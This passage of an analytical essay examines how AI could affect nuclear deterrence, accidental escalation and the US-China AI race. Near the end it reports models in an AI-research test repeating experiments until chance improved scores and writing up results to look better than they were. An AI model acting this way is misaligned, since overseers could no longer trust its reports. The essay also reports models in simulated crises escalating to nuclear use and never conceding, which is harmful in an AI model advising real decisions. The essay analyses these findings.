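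Even the 95 percent would be hard to achieve or verify, because a program learns to recognise decoys from examples, and rivals hide theirs. Winter-Levy adds that a state that knows others are watching its missile tests can alter the tests to mislead programs that learn from the data. He also lists advantages the attacker has, including firing from unexpected directions, using manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles, launching large salvos with many decoys and striking the defences themselves. He recommends a paper by the physicist Laura Grego on how the contest between missiles and defences is likely to develop.

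Most experts think missile defence technology favours the retaliating state, because that state has the attacker's advantages. It could also bypass missile defences altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and Ukraine's use of smuggled drones against Russian airfields suggests that a state could hide small nuclear weapons in its rival's territory. Missile defences could still be useful if only a few missiles survived a first strike, which is one reason they threaten a small arsenal more than a large one.

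### Command networks

The last way to prevent retaliation is to stop the launch order from reaching the weapons. Lalwani says the American command system has more than 150 parts, including infrared satellites that detect missile launches, radars, command posts on the ground and in the air, and the communications that link them. AI might help an attacker track command posts in aircraft and vehicles, or aim weapons at satellites. AI would be less useful against bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

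Cyberattack is the most plausible route and the hardest for outsiders to assess. AI has already found flaws in widely used software that people had missed for decades, and nuclear networks presumably contain flaws too. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably could not take over a warning system outright, but could use AI-discovered flaws to confuse or delay it, or to make its operators doubt what they see. Defenders can use similar AI to find and repair flaws in their own networks first.

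Nuclear powers also try to avoid depending on any one network. They send orders over several channels that use different frequencies and software, and some equipment isn't digital. An attacker would probably have to break into several systems and stay inside them for months. If the defender discovered one intrusion, it could repair the network or conclude that an attack was coming.

How long the attacker must block a launch order depends on the weapon. Half an hour might be enough to keep missiles in their silos until the attacker's warheads arrive. Mobile launchers could still fire hours or days later, and submarines months later. A cyberattack could therefore last long enough to help an attack on silos, but to stop submarines from firing it would have to work for much longer, while the defender's engineers tried to restore contact.

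Some states have also arranged to retaliate without a new order, as Britain has with the prime minister's letters to submarine commanders. The Soviet Union designed Perimeter, its partly automated launch system, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead. Cutting the communications of a state with such arrangements may itself lead to a launch.

### Why smaller arsenals are at greater risk

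Lieber and Press expect the most powerful states to be able to protect their arsenals, while weaker ones will struggle. Arithmetic supports this view. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding any one submarine, it has about a 60 percent chance of finding all of them when ten are on patrol, but a 95 percent chance when there is only one, which may be all that Britain has on patrol. Ludvik thinks Britain and France will face a greater challenge than Russia or the United States.

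Missile defence widens the gap between small and large arsenals. A defence with a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead would stop all of them 73 percent of the time if three survived a first strike, but less than 1 percent of the time if 50 did. A large arsenal can therefore lose nine tenths of its weapons and still overwhelm such a defence.

Nuclear forces are also easier to find in a small territory. North Korea has fewer roads to hide launchers on than Russia, so satellites or drones can watch a larger share of them. A great power can also afford quieter submarines, backup communications and thousands of decoys, while a poor state may have to choose between them.

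China is leaving the group of countries with vulnerable nuclear forces. Payne and Schneider think the United States probably cannot threaten all the new Chinese targets that matter for deterrence with the warheads it has deployed. Sending three warheads to each of China's 343 silos would use 1,029 of about 1,660, leaving about 630 for everything else, including mobile launchers and a reserve for Russia. But the sites where China stores most of its warheads would still be exposed to a surprise attack.

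Ludvik notes that stronger states have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear powers, but no crisis has ended in one. He credits conventional deterrence above all, along with alliances, norms and geography. North Korea's artillery, for example, can hit Seoul whether or not its nuclear missiles survive. These protections do not depend on hiding the missiles, so they will matter more if the missiles become easier to find.

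### Measurements that would settle the question

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that someone could measure.

| Target | What to measure | Result that would favour the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | How far away AI-assisted sonar detects the quietest submarine at patrol speed, and how many false alarms it raises | Ranges several times today's, in most seas and seasons, with few false alarms |
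| Submarines already found | How long a hunter can follow one unnoticed | Whole patrols, for every submarine at once |
| Mobile launchers | How long each goes unobserved, and how often AI mistakes other vehicles for it | Gaps of minutes, and few mistakes even with decoys |
| Missile defence | How many warheads get through in tests with large salvos and unfamiliar decoys | Almost none |
| Command networks | How long an attack could block every channel | Longer than submarines can wait |

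The tests would have to be blind, with one team hiding and another searching without knowing how many targets there were. They would also have to give the hiders time to adapt, because a method that works the first time may fail once the hiders have studied it. Even after good results, an attacker would have to guess how far failures in one part of a strike would spread to the others, because nobody can rehearse the whole strike.

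Governments keep most of these results secret, but some signs would be public. Stefanick argues that a system for watching whole oceans would be highly visible, since it would need large numbers of satellites or vessels and the communications to connect them. The US Navy now sends its missile submarines into the open ocean largely without escorts, because it believes nobody can find them there. If it started to protect them with other ships and submarines, that would suggest that the Navy had begun to find them in its own tests.

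## Whether AI makes war by mistake more likely

Even if disarming strikes remain infeasible, AI could help start a nuclear war that neither side wants. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina 2026) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Escalation is accidental when it results from a malfunction or an unplanned event, such as a false report of an attack. It is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but doesn't realise that the other will see its action as a move towards war.

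AI might contribute to either kind of war by mistake. Sensors could raise a false alarm, officers could trust a machine too much to question it, and fighting could move too fast for leaders to follow. Governments worried about losing control in a war might also hand launch authority to machines or local commanders, which would create new dangers.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. The system showed only five missiles, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had in fact misled the satellites.

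Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if he had passed on the warning.

Oko did not use machine learning. A modern system might tell a reflection from a rocket more reliably, since engineers can train it on the hundreds of real launches that satellites detect each year. But nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that designers would have to simulate one, which makes unpredictable errors more likely. Petrov relied on a general idea of how a war would begin, which is hard to put into training data.

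Another Soviet computer program did more harm that year. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it mainly data that fitted their belief that the United States was aggressive. Its biased estimates contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO nuclear exercise called Able Archer. An alert officer could not have caught this error as Petrov caught the false alarm, because it came from the data officials had chosen to enter and not from a faulty sensor.

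### How automation bias can cancel out a better machine

Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine, would make a future officer less likely than Petrov to doubt the computer. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a task with or without a computer aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and people did worse with it. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot missile batteries trusted software that misidentified friendly aircraft, and shot down a British jet and an American one.

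A more accurate machine can therefore make the whole system less safe. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year and officers recognise 99 percent of them. A false alarm will reach the country's leaders about once in 100 years. Now suppose a new system raises a false alarm only once in ten years, but officers trust it more and recognise only 80 percent. A false alarm will reach the leaders about once in 50 years, twice as often as before, even though the new system raises a tenth as many. False alarms would reach the leaders less often than under the old system only if officers recognised more than 90 percent of them.

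Keeping people in charge does not remove the problem. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* defines a person as "in the loop" if a weapon needs their authorisation to attack, and "on the loop" if they can only step in to stop it. An officer who approves whatever the screen recommends is formally in the loop but adds little protection. The association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* reports that some advocates want algorithms to give commanders, including the president, a list of possible responses to an attack. The president would still choose, but might never see an option the software had left out.

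### Fighting too fast for leaders to follow

Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act before an opponent can react. Horowitz thinks this speed could put pressure on nuclear forces even if they use no AI. Leaders may fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning or authorise local commanders to fire. Hurried people also rely more on intuition and less on careful reasoning.

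Automated systems can create a crisis very quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. The market recovered, but the damage from a nuclear exchange of the same length could not be reversed in that way.

*How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (Sethi, 2026) contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both governments time to find a political solution. He could slow the crisis down because Soviet ships needed days to reach Cuba. A president facing cyberattacks and drone swarms might have no similar way to gain time. If AI picks out targets and directs attacks within minutes, leaders may have to respond before their diplomats have spoken.

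Conventional fighting can also spread to nuclear forces by mistake. Some states use the same satellites and communications for their conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to blind a state's army could look like the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons.

### Perimeter and delegated authority

The Soviet Union dealt with the shortage of time by building Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion, using sensors for radiation, tremors and air pressure. If it detected one and could not communicate with the Soviet leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. In most accounts that Horowitz draws on, it would also fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Schwartz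 and Horowitz say it may still be active in some form.

Perimeter might have prevented a mistake as well as caused one. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the attack was real. The officer in the bunker would still have had to decide whether to launch. But a single nuclear accident near Moscow could have met both conditions that gave him authority, by setting off the sensors and cutting the line to the leadership, and he would have had little means of telling it from an attack.

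Leaders can delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons to people as well as to machines. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed military commanders to launch them in certain circumstances, and any of those commanders could have started a war by mistake.

Uncrewed weapons that carry nuclear warheads raise a related problem. Russia's Poseidon torpedo could in theory wait for years near an enemy coast. It could strengthen a second strike, since it would not need to return to port as often as a submarine. But if it malfunctioned or lost contact during a crisis, there would be no crew on board to judge what to do.

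### How AI could prevent mistakes

Many of these dangers would arise only if armed forces acted against their own interests. Horowitz points out that commanders want weapons that work and that they control, and that leaders dislike limiting their options in a crisis. It is hard to prove that AI will work reliably in critical systems, and this is already a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. People also make fatal errors when they are tired, angry or badly trained, and a program may do some of their tasks more safely.

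AI could also help warning systems avoid both false alarms and missed attacks by combining data from more sensors. Schwartz and Horowitz expect less benefit against an opponent with few weapons, because there would be less data to sort. AI might also find flaws in a state's own command network before an enemy did.

Confirming a missile launch faster can give a leader more time to decide whether to retaliate. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 minutes to confirm the launch, and carrying out an order to retaliate takes 5. The leader has 15 minutes to decide. If AI halves the time needed for confirmation, the leader has 20. But if a missile from a nearby submarine arrives in 10 minutes, the same improvement still leaves no time to decide. AI therefore helps most when time pressure is lowest. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025)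 predicts that AI will improve warning but also increase the risk of inadvertent escalation.

The argument that commanders want control is a good reason to doubt that many states would knowingly let a machine start a nuclear war, but it is less reassuring about flaws that nobody has noticed. Boeing wanted its 737 MAX to work, and it knew far more about flying than any government knows about fighting a nuclear war. Even so, the plane's automated flight controls contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

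### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz argues that both sides could be right, but at different times. He describes three periods in the adoption of a technology.

In the first period, people expect more of a technology than it can do, and automation bias is at its worst. A government might give software too large a role in early warning, or take more risks in a crisis because it believes AI has improved its surveillance. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous period for strategic stability. In the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he says it is easy to imagine AI in nuclear command being destabilising early on, while few people understand it.

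Disappointment and accidents then lead people to trust the technology too little, even as it keeps improving. At the start of the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loaders that already worked well, which probably made their army less effective. The danger in early warning is that officers will ignore software that correctly identifies an alarm as false.

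With enough experience, people's trust in a technology comes to match what it can do, which Horowitz calls calibration. Training can speed this up. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who know a little about AI are especially prone to overconfidence, while greater knowledge reduces automation bias. Slightly too much distrust may even be useful, since it would make officers check a reported attack once more.

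The danger also depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, armed forces will probably judge it unready and not use it. If it improves quickly, it may become safe before they depend on it. The danger is greatest at a pace in between, when a system is good enough to arouse enthusiasm but still has serious flaws.

Horowitz acknowledges that hardly any evidence exists yet, so this is a framework and not a finding. Calibration is difficult partly because it requires feedback. Crews can check a launch detector against hundreds of real launches, but they cannot learn how often software correctly recognises a nuclear attack. The technology also has to stay the same long enough for people to learn its weaknesses. Officers who know the weaknesses of one version may trust the next one too much, and armed forces that update their software often might never leave the first period.

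### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz's main claim is that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. Suppose, for example, that an automatic launch system has a 0.05 percent chance each year of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A secure state might put the yearly chance of a nuclear attack on it at 0.01 percent, so the system would add more risk than it removed even if it prevented every attack. An insecure state might put that chance at 0.2 percent and expect the system to halve it, which would remove twice as much risk as the system added.

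Overconfidence could make this a serious error. If the true chance of a mistake were 0.5 percent, the insecure state would have tripled its yearly risk of nuclear war, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, while believing it had reduced the risk.

The United States fits the theory well. It has a secure second strike, and senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016 the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues on protecting command networks from cyberattack. The department is concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. It may be confident in the American deterrent, or it may have more urgent uses for AI. The rapid adoption of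 AI in conventional war could still put pressure on other states' nuclear forces.

Russia is harder to explain. It has a large and varied arsenal, yet it has developed Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz suggests that Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and may therefore rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Fear of losing its leaders may also matter. The Soviet Union had one of the largest arsenals in history when it built Perimeter, but that arsenal would have been useless if nobody could order its use. The theory depends on what leaders believe, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Inferring that a state lacks confidence from its interest in automation does not test the theory.

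Horowitz does not say where China belongs. For decades China had a small and vulnerable arsenal, which should have made automation tempting. But it kept its warheads apart from its missiles, so an automatic system would have had almost nothing to launch. China therefore seems to have valued tight political control more than a fast response. Its larger arsenal should now make it more confident that it could retaliate, and so more cautious about automation. But if it loads its new silos and prepares to launch on warning, as American officials expect, it will depend more on early-warning software that its crews have not used for long.

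Horowitz thinks automation might appeal most to Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan faces a much larger Indian army and threatens to use nuclear weapons early to stop a conventional attack. North Korea has few places to hide its missiles, and its enemies might try to kill its leaders. Its 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system, but does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch it. Both countries have less money for testing than the United States, so they may be the least able to make automation safe.

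### Autocratic governments

Autocratic leaders have another reason to automate. Many fear a coup and promote officers more for loyalty than for skill. Horowitz argues that a leader who doubts that soldiers would obey a launch order might prefer a system with fewer people between him and the weapons. Such a system would have no role for an officer like Petrov, whose independence may have saved the Soviet state in 1983 but might seem a defect to an autocrat.

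The same fear of losing power could lead an autocrat to reject automation. If a program can launch without permission, the autocrat no longer has sole control over launches, and anyone who took over the program would have enormous power. Horowitz expects distrust of soldiers to outweigh this concern over time. North Korea is a poor test of this claim because it is both autocratic and insecure. China is a better test, and its autocratic government has so far kept control by separating warheads from missiles, without needing to automate.

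### Russian ideas of deterrence

States may also build different ideas about deterrence into their software. Zatsepina writes that *sderzhivanie*, the Russian word for deterrence, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". In Western thinking, a state deters mainly by threatening to respond, while Russian doctrine includes acting early to limit what an opponent can do, by military and other means, in both peace and war. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also calls for keeping opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

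Suppose that in a crisis Russia disperses its mobile launchers and jams some satellites to warn NATO to stay out. A NATO program trained on Western ideas about deterrence might classify these steps as preparation for an attack, even with no malfunction. NATO might then raise its own alert, which Russia could take as proof of hostile intent.

Russian military theory includes "reflexive control", which means shaping the information an opponent receives so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. If NATO relied on AI to interpret Russian movements, Russian officers might try to influence the software. A deception meant to make NATO hesitate could instead lead the software to report an imminent attack.

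Zatsepina's analysis is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear forces. In 2021 experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre called for AI to support decisions on nuclear use, but said officials should make the final decision. Zatsepina concludes that more AI will not increase stability under current conditions, because its benefits depend on trust and transparency that rivals lack.

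This conclusion is too broad. Western analysts already misread Russian doctrine without AI, as her own examples show. A program trained on Russian military writing might correct some of their mistakes, and NATO could build one without Russia's cooperation. The danger is greater if neither side understands why its own program has raised an alarm.

### AI models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI models behave in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, and each model played one of them against a copy of itself. The scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a government's survival.

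In each turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match it. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. Only the affected player learned of the change, so the opponent could not know that the attack was a mistake.

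At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. It usually held back in its four open-ended games against the other models, and it lost them all. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight against the other models. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so Payne cannot attribute the whole change to the deadline. Still, a government that tested this model only in crises without deadlines could have badly misjudged how it would behave under one.

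Accidents occurred in 86 percent of Payne's games and twice turned a limited step by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a set of strikes on military targets in the other. Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately. Each nuclear-level action in the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident. At 10 percent, the chance of at least one accident in ten such actions is 65 percent, so a long standoff becomes dangerous even if each step seems fairly safe. Payne set these rates himself, and they don't show how often real accidents happen.

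The rules explain some of this aggression. A player who took a more violent action than the opponent usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both players chose all-out war in the same turn. A model that refused to concede may therefore have been playing the game sensibly, though real leaders would have to face the retaliation.

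### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026 a larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave very different results. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. They created 9,514 prompts by placing real countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences to some versions, such as a warning that the state's survival was at stake. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. This produced about 380,000 answers.

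In the escalation scenarios, Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, and each of the other models did so in fewer than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. ERNIE recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM did so in 23 percent.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency did not imply caution.

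The models' answers depended more on which country was making the decision than on the added sentences. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because these states have different nuclear policies. A quarter of the answers they reviewed for China, for example, mentioned China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But if American planners used such a model to play North Korea, they might expect nuclear threats that its leaders would not make.

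The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format leaves out much of diplomacy. Jensen and colleagues retested some escalation prompts with a "None of the above" option, and the models chose it 19 percent of the time. Most of the alternatives the models gave resembled a listed option, often with conditions attached.

### What a simulation can show about a real crisis

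GPT-5.2 took part in both tests. It used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's games but recommended using them in fewer than 2 percent of its benchmark answers. Repetition explains part of the gap. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. The actual figure was 95 percent, so the game's rules and scenarios, and the players' reactions to each other's moves, must account for much of the rest.

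Neither result shows how likely AI advice would be to lead to a real nuclear war. People also use nuclear weapons in games. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of groups that could exploit a cyber flaw in the opponent's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack. But players know that nobody will die, and no real leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

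However, people are sometimes less aggressive than models. Jensen and colleagues cite a US-China war game, without nuclear options, in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. Such a comparison is more useful than a model's score alone because the models and the experts face the same artificial rules.

Simulations are most useful for finding weaknesses in a model that might advise a government. They can show whether its advice changes when someone repeats a question, adds a deadline or names a different country. A government has good reason not to rely on a model that fails such a test, but passing would not prove the model safe in a real crisis. Companies have also released newer models since these tests, and a military version might have its own instructions and secret data. The most informative experiment would be to give that version to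 the officers who would use it and measure whether they notice its mistakes.

### Whether automated threats are more believable

A government might also deliberately accept a higher risk of accidental war to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz's Estonia experiment tested how well this might work by comparing a Russian nuclear threat under human control with an automated one. They ran it three times, with different results. In every version, British and American intelligence had confirmed the Russian order.

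| Respondents | Did automation make a launch seem more likely? | Did it reduce support for defying Russia? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Yes | Not clearly |
| 117 British members of parliament, October 2024 | No, about 39 percent either way | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

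The wording may have affected the results. The 2023 survey included an explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the later surveys, and in 2024 the public's willingness to back down no longer differed clearly between the two versions. They also changed the method for members of parliament, who read both versions in random order, while each member of the public read only one.

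Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a reason besides uncertainty about the risk why automation made the members of parliament more willing to back down. A government may find it easier to explain to voters why it backed down if it faced an unprecedented machine.

Automation did Russia less political harm than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected. It did not make the public significantly more supportive of military spending or more opposed to nuclear disarmament, though opinion on both was already hostile to Russia. The public did think automation made an accidental launch more likely, by about 13 percentage points in the first survey, but the members of parliament did not. If Russian leaders were as unconcerned about accidents as the members of parliament, they would have less reason to hold back from automation.

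The surveys state the threat as clearly as possible, which probably exaggerates its effect. In a real crisis, NATO governments might suspect that Russian generals had secretly kept a way to stop the launch. But if the system worked as announced, during a war it would have to distinguish a NATO attack from a training flight or a false sensor reading. A mistake like Oko's would lead to a launch unless somebody could override the system in time.

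## Whether a lead in AI could become rule over other states

To rule other states, a country would have to keep its lead in AI, turn that lead into military superiority, and then govern the people it had defeated. Politicians tend to jump from the first step to the last. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes President Trump on the AI race: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period."

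### How far ahead American AI is

In early December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, held all of the top ten places in a ranking of AI models by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points.

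Part of that change comes from a revision of the test. Artificial Analysis now gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model carries out alone, which exposed weaknesses in Chinese models. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, because the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

Other measures show the two countries almost level. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. A small gap in scores can still mean a large difference in error rates. If one model answers 97 percent of questions correctly and another 94 percent, the second makes twice as many mistakes.

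Time gaps are more useful for judging a military lead. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the gap could reach nine months. Rankings of public models leave out any that companies or armed forces keep private, and none of these figures measures how well a model can find submarines or plan a military campaign.

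AI methods spread quickly. According to Epoch AI, a laboratory with fewer chips can keep up by inventing better algorithms, copying the leaders' innovations, or training its models on the output of theirs. Only the first could put it ahead. Most Chinese laboratories also publish their models, and Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, finds that this openness has helped China stay close to the leaders despite its shortage of chips. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese companies, so slowing down one of them would not achieve much.

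Any government can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months.

Computing power is harder to copy than a model. A state that stole the best model but had a tenth of its rival's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026) discusses a forecast that the two companies may control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years because they can outbid everyone else. An American lead in the number of AIs at work could therefore last longer than a lead in their quality.

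### Whether AI research could speed itself up

The gap would widen if AI sped up research more in one country than in the other. The best evidence that AI is speeding up research at all comes from METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week study, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier.

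That figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

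If the figure of two is right, Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast, according to an estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra settles on a factor of about ten because good ideas also become harder to find. She says that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

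For example, a Chinese laboratory might start seven months behind and keep to the old pace while the American leader moves twice as fast. After a year, the leader would have made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the Chinese laboratory 12, so the gap would have grown from seven months' worth to 19. If the leader moved only 1.1 times as fast, the gap would grow to about eight. It would not grow at all if the Chinese laboratory sped up by the same factor, which it might do by using AI in its own research.

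AI can also help researchers more easily than it can replace them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training method. The goal was to match a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly its method ran, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably read the human paper did better but still did not match its method.

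The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues mainly by comparison with mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without being good at inventing new theories. Mathematicians value theories for their own sake, but AI companies mostly care whether a change improves a model. Persistence and wide reading might therefore take AI further in AI research than in mathematics. He also reports that by August 2026 Claude was leading more than 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February.

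In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50 percent.

Owen and Bye's test counts against the shorter forecasts, because it involved finding a training method with a measurable payoff, which Patel expects AI to be good at. But the test covered only one problem, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. A government should not count on an intelligence explosion, but even Erdil's estimate of 20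 percent is too high to ignore.

### From a better model to a stronger army

The country that invents a weapon often gains less from it than the country that learns to use it well. Britain built the first tanks and the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck during the First World War. When Germany attacked France in 1940, it had no more tanks than its opponents, and many of its tanks were lighter. But most German tanks had radios, which many French ones lacked, and their crews had trained to fight alongside aircraft and infantry. Britain fell behind in carriers partly because its air force controlled the navy's aircraft until shortly before the Second World War. In 1941 the Royal Navy was still attacking ships with biplanes, while Japan sent six carriers together against Pearl Harbor.

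In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz explains such cases by how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He attributes America's rise in the late nineteenth century to how widely it spread engineering skills, while Germany led in several of the newest industries.

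The atomic bomb was an exception, because one trained crew could use it without reform of the air force. Some uses of AI may resemble it. A program that breaks into an enemy's networks needs little new doctrine, whereas replacing fighter squadrons with drones would change careers, budgets and bases. Horowitz's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that armed forces are often conservative about new capabilities. A technical lead also has limits. The United States used the best AI in the world against Iran in 2026 and still could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz without unacceptable losses.

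Advanced AI might do the work of military adoption itself. It could write the manuals, test tactics in simulation, reorganise supplies and plan new factories. It could also remove the need to train people, which is the slowest part of military reform. Once one copy of a program has learned to fly a drone, every other copy can do it too, so an army mostly of machines could learn a new tactic overnight.

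Building and testing weapons would still take time. Consider a weapon that needs four years of design, paperwork and planning, then six years of building, testing and training. If AI did the first stage ten times faster, the weapon would be ready in 6.4 years instead of ten. For it to be ready in one year, AI would also have to speed up the second stage tenfold, which would take robots, factories and test ranges. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who make the same objection, that even the most brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production.

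If a rival starts seven months later and builds equally fast, the leader has only seven months to use the weapon before the rival has it too. The rival might also sabotage the project before the leader finishes it.

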